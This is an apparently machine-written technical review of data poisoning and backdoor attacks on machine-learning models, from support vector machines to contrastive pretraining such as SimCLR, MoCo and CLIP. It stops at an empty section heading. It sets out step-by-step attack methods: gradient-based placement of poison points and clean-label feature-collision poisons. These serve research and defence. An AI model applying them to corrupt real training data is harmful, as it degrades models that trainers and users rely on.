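# Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks, from Support Vector Machines to Self-Supervised and Multimodal Pretraining

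## Training data as a point of attack

Data poisoning attacks a machine-learning model through its training data. An image classifier begins as a neural network with random weights. The trainer, meaning whoever collects the data and trains the model, runs labelled photographs through the network and adjusts the weights until the outputs agree with the labels. An attacker who can add or alter a few training examples has some influence over the weights, even without direct access to the model. The idea predates modern image recognition. The US standards agency NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) traces it to a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms and a 2008 attack on spam filters.

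Evasion attacks alter the test inputs to a trained model and leave its weights unchanged. Typically, the attacker changes an image too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the model answer incorrectly. Poisoning instead puts the fault in the weights, so everyone who uses the model has it.

Attackers can sometimes get examples into a training set just by publishing them. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, attribute this exposure to scale, because trainers need so much data that they automate and outsource its collection without trustworthy human supervision. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, describe a real case in which extremists submitted pictures of wheeled ovens tagged as Jewish baby strollers to corrupt Google's image search. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*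 (2020) cites a survey of 28 industry organisations that feared poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning, though the survey measured concern rather than actual incidents.

### Three goals

The crudest attacks try to make the model misclassify as many ordinary test inputs as possible. Cinà and colleagues call this indiscriminate poisoning. The 2012 attack on support vector machines, a kind of classifier widely used before deep networks, is an example. The weakness of such attacks is that a trainer who measures accuracy on trustworthy held-out images will see it drop.

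A targeted attack tries to make the model misclassify one image, the target image, as a class the attacker chooses, the desired class, without reducing overall accuracy. Suppose the target image is a photograph of a delivery van and the desired class is "bird". The poisoned model classifies other vans correctly but classifies this one as a bird, although nobody has altered the photograph. A held-out test set will almost never contain that photograph.

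A backdoor lets the attacker target many images rather than just one. During training, the model learns to associate a trigger, often a small patch of fixed pixels, with the attacker's chosen class. It then assigns that class to images containing the trigger and classifies other images correctly. The attack also requires access to test inputs to add the trigger. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

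The word "target" has several meanings in these papers. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, use it for both the image they want misclassified and the label they want it to receive. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, use "target category" for the class the attacker wants the model to predict; the attacker also pastes the trigger on that class's training images. In work on single-image attacks, "target class" can mean the target image's true class, and the class the attacker wants is then called the "base class". From here on, "target image" means only the one test image that the attacker wants misclassified in a targeted attack, and "desired class" means the class the attacker wants as output, whatever term a paper uses.

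Attack success rate also has two meanings. For a backdoor, it can be measured on a single trained model by pasting the trigger on thousands of test images and counting how many the model assigns to the desired class. An attack on one target image either succeeds or fails on each model, so its success rate has to be the share of trained models on which it succeeds. Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models to measure theirs.

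### What the attacker knows and controls

Two attacks with the same goal can differ enormously in what they demand of the attacker. Six questions bring out most of the difference.

- Does the attacker know the training data? Some attacks assume all of it. Others assume only images from a similar source, enough to build a stand-in dataset. Someone who posts pictures for an unknown scraper to find may know none of it.
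- Does the attacker know the model, that is, its architecture and perhaps its weights? Full knowledge of model and data makes a white-box attack. NIST calls this a very strong assumption, useful mainly for testing the worst case. Without such knowledge, according to Cinà and colleagues, most poisoning attacks rely on a substitute model: the attacker trains one, computes the poisons against it and counts on their carrying over.
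- Does the attacker choose the labels? In a dirty-label attack the poisoned examples carry wrong labels of the attacker's choosing. In a clean-label attack they carry the label a careful human would give, so a human check of the labels finds nothing wrong. With unlabelled data the question lapses, though the attacker still decides what the pictures show.
- Does the attacker control the training? Usually not. But a trainer may hand the whole job to an outside firm, or download a pretrained network from a stranger, and an attacker in that position can set the weights directly.
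- Can the attacker alter the test input? Backdoors depend on it. A targeted attack does without, but the attacker must then know the target image in advance, an assumption that Cinà and colleagues found earlier papers had left unstated.
- How many examples can the attacker place?

Papers tend to report the amount of poisoned data as a poisoning rate, the poisoned share of the training set. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* objects that even at a fixed rate, an attack's success can depend strongly on the size of the dataset, which experimenters had not standardised. The absolute number of poisoned samples is also needed to judge how much work an attack takes. One per cent of 50,000 images is 500, which one person could upload in an afternoon, while one per cent of 400 million is 4 million.

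### Encoders and linear probes

Many attacks on pretraining target an encoder, a model that is not yet a classifier. An encoder is a network $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a vector $h = f(x)$, called the image's embedding or its position in feature space. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer network common in these experiments, the vector has 2,048 entries. A good encoder places photographs of cats near one another and far from photographs of trucks, so a very simple classifier can tell them apart. A linear classifier has one weight vector $w_c$ and one offset $b_c$ for each class $c$, computes the score $w_c \cdot h + b_c$, and picks the class with the highest score. Training only this layer on the embeddings of labelled images, with the encoder frozen, produces a linear probe. Researchers use the probe's accuracy as a proxy for the encoder's quality. Attacks on encoders also need a linear probe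 or something similar to cause a misclassification, because the encoder itself does not assign classes.

A trainer with a pretrained encoder can retrain only the last layer, as in a linear probe, or fine-tune all the layers on the new task. A trainer can also start from random weights, which is called training from scratch. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared all three methods on ImageNet-1K, a benchmark of about 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes, using a large vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a grid of patches). Accuracy was 73.5% with the linear probe, 84.9% with fine-tuning of all layers, and 82.5% with training from scratch.

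The choice matters to an attacker who wants to poison the labelled data. If the encoder is frozen, the embeddings don't change, so anyone who has the same encoder can compute exactly where each poisoned image will lie in feature space. If all layers are trained, the embeddings change as the model learns from the poisoned data. If the trainer starts from scratch, the attacker has no existing feature space to use for the calculation. Cinà and colleagues use "fine-tuning" for retraining the classifier on top of an unchanged encoder, but in this report it means training all layers.

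### Learning from images without labels

Self-supervised learning trains an encoder on unlabelled data, using a task built from the data itself. This saves the cost of annotation but also removes the only stage at which a person would have looked at every image. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, trained their MoCo method on 940 million public Instagram images as well as on ImageNet. Saha and colleagues note that inspecting such a collection by hand would cost about as much as labelling it.

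SimCLR, from Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, is the easiest version to follow. The trainer draws a batch of $N$ images and makes two views of each, by cropping it at random, distorting its colours and blurring it. That gives $2N$ views. The encoder turns each view into an embedding $h$, and a small extra network, which the trainer throws away afterwards, turns $h$ into a shorter vector $z$. The task is to pick out, for each view, the other view of the same image. If views $i$ and $j$ come from one image, the loss (the number that training tries to make small) is

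$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. The temperature $\tau$ is positive, and smaller values amplify differences in similarity. The index $k$ runs over all $2N$ views except $i$, so the denominator includes the partner $j$ and the $2(N-1)$ views of other images, which are the negative examples. The full loss averages $\ell_{i,j}$ over all matching pairs, counting both $(i,j)$ and $(j,i)$.

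Take two images and four views, with $\tau = 0.5$. The first image gives $z_1 = (1, 0)$ and $z_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$, the second $z_3 = (0, 1)$ and $z_4 = (-0.6, 0.8)$. All four have length 1, so the similarities are plain dot products. From $z_1$ they are 0.8 to its partner $z_2$, 0 to $z_3$ and −0.6 to $z_4$. Dividing by 0.5 and taking exponentials gives 4.95, 1 and 0.30, and so

$$\ell_{1,2} = -\log \frac{4.95}{4.95 + 1 + 0.30} \approx 0.23$$

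The loss starting from $z_2$ is higher, 0.63, because $z_3$, a view of the other image, is fairly close to $z_2$ (similarity 0.6). The average loss over all four views is 0.43. If the encoder had swapped the positions of $z_2$ and $z_3$, $\ell_{1,2}$ would have been 1.83. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, which pulls matching views together and pushes the rest apart.

The formula has no term for objects, so any feature that identifies the partner will lower the loss. Chen and colleagues encountered this problem when they altered images only by cropping. Most crops of one image had a similar mix of colours, and they conjecture that the network could match views by colour alone. Distorting the colours removes that shortcut, and combining it with cropping gave far better embeddings in their tests.

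MoCo uses nearly the same loss, with one matching view and $K$ negative examples in the denominator. But it takes the negatives from a queue of vectors computed for recent batches, so $K$ does not depend on how many images fit in memory at once. A second encoder computes the queued vectors. Its weights $\theta_k$ slowly follow the main encoder's weights $\theta_q$ through the update $\theta_k \leftarrow m\theta_k + (1-m)\theta_q$ after each step, with $m = 0.999$ by default.

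BYOL, which Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, introduced, drops the negative examples. One network receives a view and tries to predict the vector that a slowly updated copy of it produces for the other view. (The paper calls the copy the "target network", a further sense of the word.) With $p$ for the prediction and $z'$ for the copy's vector, the loss is

$$2 - 2\,\mathrm{sim}(p, z')$$

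A similarity of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.4, regardless of the other images in the batch. In principle, a network could reach a loss of zero without learning anything by returning the same vector for every image. Grill and colleagues did not see this collapse in their experiments. They hypothesize that the slow copying and the extra prediction step, which only one of the two networks has, together prevent it.

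Masked autoencoders learn by reconstructing hidden parts of an image rather than by comparing views of it. The method of He and colleagues cuts an image into patches, typically 196, hides 75% of them at random, and passes only the rest to the encoder. A smaller network, the decoder, then fills in the pixels of the hidden patches. The loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches alone, and the trainer discards the decoder after training. The method barely needs the cropping and colour changes on which SimCLR depends. Without them, accuracy after fine-tuning fell only from 84.9% to 84.0%.

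These methods are several years old but remain the common points of comparison. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) uses SimCLR as its main example. A review by Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, lists SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL as popular frameworks alongside CLIP, which learns from images and text together.

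### Matching images with captions

CLIP comes from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet, by searching for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and keeping up to 20,000 pairs per query. They trained two encoders together, one for images and one for text, whose vectors have the same length and so share one space. In a batch of $N$ pairs there are $N \times N$ ways to combine an image with a text, and $N$ of them are real. Writing $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between image $i$ and text $j$, the loss is

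$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)} - \log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_{ji}/\tau)}\right]$$

The left-hand term is small when each image is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and the right-hand term is small when each caption is closer to its own image than to the other images. This is contrastive learning with the caption replacing the second view. Radford and colleagues offer another interpretation, in which each training step, at their batch size of 32,768, resembles a classification problem with 32,768 classes. In this problem, each class has one example and a caption as its name, so whoever writes a caption is choosing a label.

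Because CLIP embeds images and sentences in the same space, it can perform zero-shot classification, which needs no linear probe. The user writes a sentence for each class, by default "A photo of a {label}.", and computes its embedding. A new image is assigned to the class whose sentence has the closest embedding. Averaging the embeddings of 80 differently worded sentences per class improves accuracy, and the best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way without using any of ImageNet's labelled training images. Users can also train a linear probe on the image encoder, and Carlini and Terzis assume that the attacker cannot control how anyone uses the encoder after pretraining.

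## Poisoning a support vector machine

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) needed hardly any mathematics to attack SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter that learns a spam score for every word and combines the scores of the words in a new message. Their attacker sends "dictionary" emails, which are filled with ordinary English words. The recipients correctly label these emails as spam and retrain the filter on them, so the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate mail. In one version, each email contained the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups. With 101 such emails, 1% of a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. The emails were so long that, at 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. As a defence, the same group measured how much each new email reduced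 the filter's accuracy and rejected the harmful ones. In preliminary tests, this caught every dictionary email but missed emails aimed at blocking one particular future message, because these did not noticeably reduce accuracy on existing mail.

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, class poisoning as "causative" and evasion as "exploratory". They also separate targeted from indiscriminate attacks, and attacks on integrity, which aim to get harmful inputs let through, from attacks on availability, which aim to get harmless ones blocked. The dictionary emails are a causative, indiscriminate attack on availability. Other researchers had poisoned anomaly detectors, which learn a profile of normal network traffic and flag whatever departs from it. But Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient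 Optimization*, point out that these early attacks did not carry over easily to other learning algorithms. The dictionary attack, for instance, can be so simple because SpamBayes scores each word separately, so adding a word to the email never weakens the effect of another.

### Margin, error and reserve points

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) replaced such tailored tricks with a calculation. In 2022 it won the Test of Time award at ICML, where it had first appeared. The committee considered it one of the earliest and most influential papers on poisoning, according to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022).

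A support vector machine, in its simplest form, separates two classes with a flat boundary. Give one class the label $y = +1$ and the other $y = -1$. The machine computes a score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ for an input $x$ and assigns the class by the sign of the score. Many boundaries may separate the training points, and training picks the one with the widest empty strip, or margin, on either side. Since real classes overlap, it also allows points to violate the margin at a price:

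$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \max(0,\ 1 - y_i f(x_i))$$

The first term is small when the margin is wide. The second is the hinge loss, which is zero for a point on the correct side and outside the margin, and otherwise grows in proportion to the point's distance from that region. The constant $C$ sets the weight of the hinge loss relative to the first term.

At the minimum, $w$ is a weighted sum of the training points, $w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$. Every weight $\alpha_i$ lies between 0 and $C$, and the weights of the two classes balance, so that $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$. Three kinds of training point follow:

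- Reserve points lie safely beyond the margin ($y_i f(x_i) > 1$) and have weight 0. Deleting one changes nothing.
- Margin points lie exactly on the edge of the margin ($y_i f(x_i) = 1$), with a weight between 0 and $C$.
- Error points lie inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary ($y_i f(x_i) < 1$), and have the maximum weight, $C$.

A poisoned point therefore has an effect only if it is outside the reserve group. The cap $C$ limits the point's weight but not its position, so a point far from the rest of the data can still change $w$ substantially.

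To learn a curved boundary, the trainer replaces each dot product $x_i \cdot x_j$ with a kernel, a function $K(x_i, x_j)$ that measures similarity differently. The score becomes $f(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j y_j K(x_j, x) + b$, and the three groups remain.

### Two nested optimisations

The attacker adds one point $x_c$ with a fixed label $y_c$ and looks for the position that does the most damage. To measure damage, the attacker keeps a separate validation set of correctly labelled examples and adds up the hinge loss on them. Muñoz-González and colleagues write the general problem as one optimisation inside another:

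$$\max_{x_c}\ L(D_{\mathrm{val}}, \hat{w}) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat{w} \in \arg\min_{w}\ \mathcal{L}(D_{\mathrm{tr}} \cup \{(x_c, y_c)\},\ w)$$

The attack is a bilevel problem. In the inner problem, the trainer fits the weights to the training data $D_{\mathrm{tr}}$ plus the poison by minimising the training objective $\mathcal{L}$. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the poison to maximise the loss $L$ of the resulting model on the validation data $D_{\mathrm{val}}$. The poison is not in the validation set, so it affects the outer loss only through the trained model. In principle the attacker could retrain the machine for every possible position of $x_c$, but even a small digit image has 784 pixels, which gives far too many positions to try.

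Biggio and colleagues avoid the search by working out how the trained machine responds when the poison moves a tiny distance. Two conditions hold at the trainer's minimum. Each margin point satisfies $y_i f(x_i) = 1$, and the weights satisfy $\sum_j \alpha_j y_j = 0$. Now shift one coordinate $u$ of $x_c$ slightly. If no point changes group, the reserve points keep weight 0, the error points keep weight $C$, and the weights of the margin points have to adjust so that both conditions still hold. Differentiating the conditions gives, with $S$ for the set of margin points,

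$$\sum_{j \in S} y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j)\frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial u} + y_i \frac{\partial b}{\partial u} = -\alpha_c\, y_i y_c \frac{\partial K(x_i, x_c)}{\partial u} \quad \text{for each } i \in S$$

$$\sum_{j \in S} y_j \frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial u} = 0$$

With $s$ margin points these are $s + 1$ linear equations in $s + 1$ unknowns, the rates of change of the $s$ weights and of $b$. Solving them predicts the retrained machine without retraining it. The score of a validation point $x_k$ then changes at the rate

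$$\frac{\partial f(x_k)}{\partial u} = \sum_{j \in S} y_j K(x_j, x_k)\frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial u} + \alpha_c\, y_c \frac{\partial K(x_c, x_k)}{\partial u} + \frac{\partial b}{\partial u}$$

and its hinge loss, where that is above zero, at the rate $-y_k\, \partial f(x_k)/\partial u$. Adding these rates over the validation set, one coordinate of $x_c$ at a time, gives the gradient, the direction in which the damage grows fastest.

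A case with four points shows both kinds of response. Let $C = 1$, with a linear kernel. The clean data are a negative point at $(-2, 0)$ and positive points at $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$, and the poison is at $(1, t)$ with a negative label. For $t$ between about −1.2 and 1.2, training gives $w = (0.5, -t)$ and $b = 0$. The points at $(-2, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$ are margin points with weight 0.375 each, and the other two are error points with weight 1. If the poison moves right, the two margin weights rise by 0.25 per unit of distance, which cancels the poison's effect on $w$, and the boundary stays where it was. If the poison moves up, no other point can cancel the effect, and the boundary tilts. If the validation set is a single positive point at $(1, 2)$, its score is $0.5 - 2t$ and its hinge loss is $0.5 + 2t$, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the poison's position points straight up.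 Once $t$ passes 0.25, the machine misclassifies the validation point.

The gradient depends on the poison only through derivatives of the kernel, so the attacker can compute an actual input, such as an image, even when the boundary is curved. Biggio and colleagues contrast this with earlier attacks on nonlinear methods, which produced a point in the kernel's feature space that the attacker had no practical way of turning into data.

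### Climbing the error surface

The full attack runs as follows.

1. Copy a training point from one class and give the copy the label of the other class.
2. Train the machine on the clean data plus this point.
3. Compute the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the point's position.
4. Move the point a small fixed distance in that direction.
5. Retrain, and repeat from step 3 until the validation loss stops rising appreciably.

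The steps have to be small because the prediction fails as soon as a point changes group. Retraining after every step corrects for such changes, and it takes little compute because a known method updates the previous solution instead of starting afresh. If the copy starts too close to the region of its new label, it can turn into a reserve point. Its weight $\alpha_c$ and the gradient are then both zero, and the attack stalls. Even from a good starting point, the attack is only guaranteed to reach a local maximum, because the validation loss has several peaks as a function of $x_c$.

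To test gradient ascent on the hinge loss, Biggio and colleagues drew two classes of points in the plane from Gaussian distributions centred at $(-1.5, 0)$ and $(1.5, 0)$, each with variance 0.6 along both axes. They used 25 training points and 500 validation points per class. The attack took a random point from the right-hand class, relabelled it as left-hand, and moved it to increase the loss. Exhaustive search is feasible in two dimensions, so they also trained a separate machine for positions of the poison throughout a square around the data and mapped the true error. With a flat boundary, the error surface had no upper limit, and the poison moved outward until it reached a corner of the box they had confined it to. With a Gaussian kernel, whose similarity fades with distance, the poison stopped at a good local maximum of the hinge loss, which was also the point of highest classification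 error in the area. The maps also showed that the hinge loss tracks the error rate closely enough to replace it as the attacker's objective. The attacker needs a substitute because the number of errors stays constant under most small moves and so has no useful gradient.

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on real images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in 28 × 28 greyscale pixels. They trained linear support vector machines with $C = 1$ to tell apart 7 and 1, 9 and 8, or 4 and 0. Each machine had 100 training samples, and the attacker had 500 validation samples. In the runs they show, one poisoned point raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run began with a copied digit under the wrong label, so the initial error measured the effect of a single random label flip, and the optimised point did much more damage. Optimisation also changed the digits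 visibly, as a 7 labelled as 1 lost the slant of its lower stroke, a 9 labelled as 8 grew a rounder bottom, and a 4 labelled as 0 gained a ring of noise around its edge.

These are chosen examples, and the machine fitted 784 pixel weights to only 100 images, so any one image could strongly affect the result. When Biggio and colleagues added more poisoned points and averaged over random draws of the data, the error grew steadily with the poisoned share but varied widely between draws, which they attributed to the small training and validation sets. The experiment shows that a single well-placed point can severely degrade a small linear classifier, which random label noise does not do. It does not show how many points an attacker would need against a classifier trained on a thousand times as much data.

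### What the attacker has to know

The attacker in this experiment knows that the trainer uses a support vector machine, has the whole training set, and sets the poison's label, but does not alter the test images or the training procedure. Biggio and colleagues concede that knowledge of the training data is generally unrealistic. They assume it because it gives a worst case, the most harm such an attacker could do, and because a real attacker could draw a surrogate training set from the same source and compute the poison on that. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) repeats the surrogate argument with the example of an attacker who records network traffic to imitate an intrusion detector's training data, but leaves testing it in a poisoning experiment to future work.

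The assumption that the attacker controls the label is harder to defend, and Biggio and colleagues call it an important practical limitation. Their attack point is a dirty-label poison. It starts as an image of a 7 labeled 1, and a person who checked the 100 training images might well have thrown it out. If trusted people assign the labels, the attacker has to find a point that does damage under whatever label they choose. The spam attack of 2008 did this, since its emails really were spam, but nobody had yet shown how to do it with images.

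A further limitation is that an attacker who has found the ideal feature values must still construct an input that produces them. In spam filtering, for example, the classifier works on features computed from a message, so the attacker must write an email with those feature values. This limitation hardly affects images. In MNIST the features are the pixels, so the solution of the optimisation is already a picture.

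### Differentiating through a neural network

The same method soon worked for other classifiers and for regression. The attacker writes down the conditions that hold at the trainer's minimum, differentiates them, and solves the resulting linear system to find how the minimum shifts when the poisoned data change. But these models all had convex training problems, in which every minimum is global. Muñoz-González and colleagues give two reasons why the method is hard to apply to neural networks. The first is that the linear system involves the second derivatives of the training loss for every pair of weights, so a network with $p$ weights needs memory of order $p^2$ and time of order $p^3$. At 450,000 weights, a small network by later standards, the matrix has about 200 billion entries. Standard numerical methods avoid storing the matrix, but they do not solve the second problem, which is that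 the equations hold only at an exact minimum and neural network training normally stops well short of one.

Back-gradient optimisation, which Muñoz-González and colleagues took over from work on tuning training settings, gives up on the minimum. It treats training as what the computer actually carries out, a sequence of $T$ updates

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(w_t, x_c)$$

with step size $\eta$. The final weights $w_T$ are then an ordinary, if very long, function of the poison $x_c$, and the chain rule applies. The calculation runs backwards from the last update. It starts with $v = \nabla_w L(w_T)$, the sensitivity of the validation loss to the final weights, and with a gradient $d$ of zero. At each update it adds to $d$ the effect that the poison had through that update, and carries $v$ one step further back:

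$$d \leftarrow d - \eta\, v^\top \nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w \mathcal{L}, \qquad v \leftarrow v - \eta\, \nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L}\, v$$

For both updates, the attacker can compute the required matrix-vector products from a couple of ordinary gradients, without forming the matrix. The updates also need the weights from every step of training. The method recovers each earlier set of weights from the later one by running the training update in reverse, so it doesn't have to store them all. The amount of computation grows in proportion to $T$, and a shortened training run gives a usable gradient.

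The attack worked well on simple models. Muñoz-González and colleagues trained spam classifiers on 100 emails and added up to 20 poisoning examples. When the attacker controlled about 15% of the data, the error rose to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and to 25% for a small neural network with ten hidden neurons. They also tried a directed version of the attack on MNIST, using all ten digits, to make logistic regression, another linear classifier, misread 8s as 3s. Adding fewer than 40 poisoning examples to 1,000 training images raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50%, while the error on 3s rose only slightly.

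The same method had almost no effect on a convolutional network, the usual design for images. The network had more than 450,000 weights and learned to distinguish the digits 1, 5 and 6 from 1,000 images. Ten optimised poisons, 1% of the data, raised its error slightly, but not significantly. In the same setting, the error of logistic regression rose from 2% to 4.3% with optimised poisons, but only to 2.1% with randomly flipped labels. This suggests that the deep network was harder to poison, though the effect on the linear model was also small at this dose. Muñoz-González and colleagues ran the test on only five splits of the data and describe it as a proof of concept.

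They also tested attacks in which the attacker guesses the wrong model. Poisons computed on one linear classifier hurt another linear classifier about as much as they hurt the original, and hurt the small spam network somewhat less. In the digit test, poisons computed on logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network. The attacker still knew the exact training set in all these trials, so none of them tested the use of substitute data, which Biggio and colleagues had proposed.

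### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, came to the same mathematics from statistics, where influence functions had served since the 1970s to find the data points on which a fitted model leans most. Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that minimise the average loss over $n$ training examples, and suppose one example $z$ gets a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The new minimum lies a short distance $\Delta$ away, and the gradient of the loss is zero there too. To first order that means $H\Delta + \epsilon\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta) = 0$, where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Hence

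$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

The gradient on the right measures how the example's loss changes with the weights. The inverse Hessian converts this gradient into a change in the weights, which is large in directions where the training loss has low curvature. Removing the example corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$.

An attacker wants to alter the example and not to remove it. If $\delta$ is a small change to the pixels of a training image, the loss on a test image changes by approximately

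$$-\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_{\mathrm{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \big[\nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)\big]\, \delta$$

Reading the expression from right to left, the pixel change alters the gradient with respect to the weights, which shifts the weights and so changes the loss on the test image. Koh and Liang note that this attack is mathematically equivalent to the one on support vector machines. However, they aimed to misclassify one target image rather than damage the model generally, and they left the altered training image's label unchanged.

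Their classifier was Inception v3, a large pretrained image network, with every layer frozen except the last. They trained the last layer on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish, and it classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. They then targeted each of the 591 in turn, altering training images in small steps along the gradient and retraining after each step. Altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction on 335 of the targets, or 57%. Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. A single altered image could also flip several targets at once, and in one trial it flipped 16 of 30 photographs of the same dog. The most useful images to alter were ambiguous ones, such as a photograph containing both a dog and a fish, because the model already classified them with low confidence and they had a strong effect on training.

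These success rates depend on assumptions that favor the attacker, who knows the network and all the training data and can edit images already in the training set. The edits were so small that each altered image had the same 8-bit representation as the original. This made them invisible, but saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round them away, so an attacker could not have delivered these particular poisons by posting them online. Koh and Liang also expected the attack to become harder with more training data.

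The formula assumes a smooth, strictly convex loss and weights at the exact minimum, but it can still work well when these conditions aren't met. For a small convolutional network that had not finished training, the predicted and actual effects of removing single examples had a correlation of 0.86. Koh and Liang had to replace the hinge loss with a smoothed version, because its second derivative doesn't reflect how close a point is to the kink. The approximation also gets worse with larger changes to the data. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, warn that it can be inaccurate when a whole group of examples is removed. An average, the simplest possible model, shows why. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 have an average of 4. If 10 is removed, the formula predicts a drop of 1.5, and the true drop is 2. If both 3 and 10 are removed,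 it predicts 1.25, and the true drop is 2.5. An attacker who adds many poisons at once has the same problem. The remedy is to retrain after each small step, as both Biggio's group and Koh and Liang did, but this takes a lot of computation when all of a network's layers have to be trained. MetaPoison, a later attack on networks trained from scratch, therefore went back to differentiating through a few updates at a time.

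Koh and Liang also measured how much their alterations changed the images. In pixel space, the change was less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, but in the frozen network's feature space it was about as large as the corresponding distance. A trainer who inspected the embeddings might therefore have noticed it. The "poison frogs" attack of 2018 optimized directly for such a shift in feature space, so the attacker did not need the Hessian.

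## Poison frogs: correctly labelled poisons

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduces a targeted attack in which the attacker controls neither the target nor the training labels. In the paper's example, a retailer wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. She cannot edit that email or control how the filter's trainers label their data, but she can send them emails of her own. For images, the attacker makes a picture that people label "frog" but that the network represents almost the same way as one particular photograph of an airplane. A network retrained on this picture may then classify the airplane as a frog too.

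### Feature collision

The attacker chooses a target image $t$ and a base image $b$, which is an ordinary picture from the desired class. Let $f(x)$ be the embedding of an image $x$ in the layer just before the classifier. The poison $p$ is the solution of

$$p = \arg\min_x\ \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2$$

The left-hand term measures how far the poison's embedding is from the target's, and the right-hand term measures how far its pixels are from those of the base image. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance between them. A good solution looks like $b$ to a person but has an embedding close to that of $t$. Shafahi and colleagues call this a feature collision.

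The labeller sees only the pixels, so a slightly altered frog gets the correct label, "frog", which is also the label the attacker wants. An attacker who controlled the labels could skip the calculation and add the target image itself to the training set, mislabelled as "frog". Feature collision produces nearly the same training point in feature space, but from an image that an honest labeller would call a frog.

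To find the poison, the attacker starts from $x = b$ and repeats two steps:

1. The forward step moves the image towards the target in feature space, by gradient descent with step size $\lambda$: $\hat{x} = x - \lambda \nabla_x \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2$.
2. The backward step pulls the result part of the way back to the base image: $x = (\hat{x} + \lambda\beta b)/(1 + \lambda\beta)$.

Strictly, this backward step corresponds to a penalty weight of $\beta/2$, not $\beta$, but the difference hardly matters because the attacker tunes $\beta$ until the poison looks realistic.

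It may seem odd that an image can keep its appearance and still change its embedding so much. Take a network whose only feature is the sum of 100 pixels, and suppose the target's sum is 20 higher than the base image's. All pixels count equally, so the best poison changes each of them by the same amount $\delta$, and the objective becomes

$$(20 - 100\delta)^2 + 100\beta\delta^2$$

With $\beta = 1$, the minimum is at $\delta = 20/101$, or about 0.2, and the remaining feature gap is $20 - 100 \times 20/101 = 20/101$. Changing 100 pixels by about 0.2 each therefore closes 99% of the gap. If the feature depended on a single pixel, the minimum would be at $\delta = 10$, leaving a gap of 10.

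In this example, the iterative method gets close quickly. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the first round raises each pixel by about 0.04 and cuts the gap from 20 to 16. Each of the next few rounds removes roughly a fifth of the remaining gap. Real embeddings are not linear, but they respond approximately linearly to very small pixel changes, and a photograph has many thousands of pixels to spread the change across. This fits Shafahi and colleagues' observation that higher-resolution base images needed fewer iterations.

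Before retraining, the network would classify the poison as the target's class, so the poison is also an adversarial example, the kind of altered image used in evasion attacks. In a defence called adversarial training, trainers sometimes add such images to the training data under their correct labels to make a model more robust. Shafahi and colleagues exploit a side effect of this defence. As the model learns to classify the altered frog as a frog, it can start to misclassify the unaltered airplane that is close to it in feature space.

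### One poison against a frozen network

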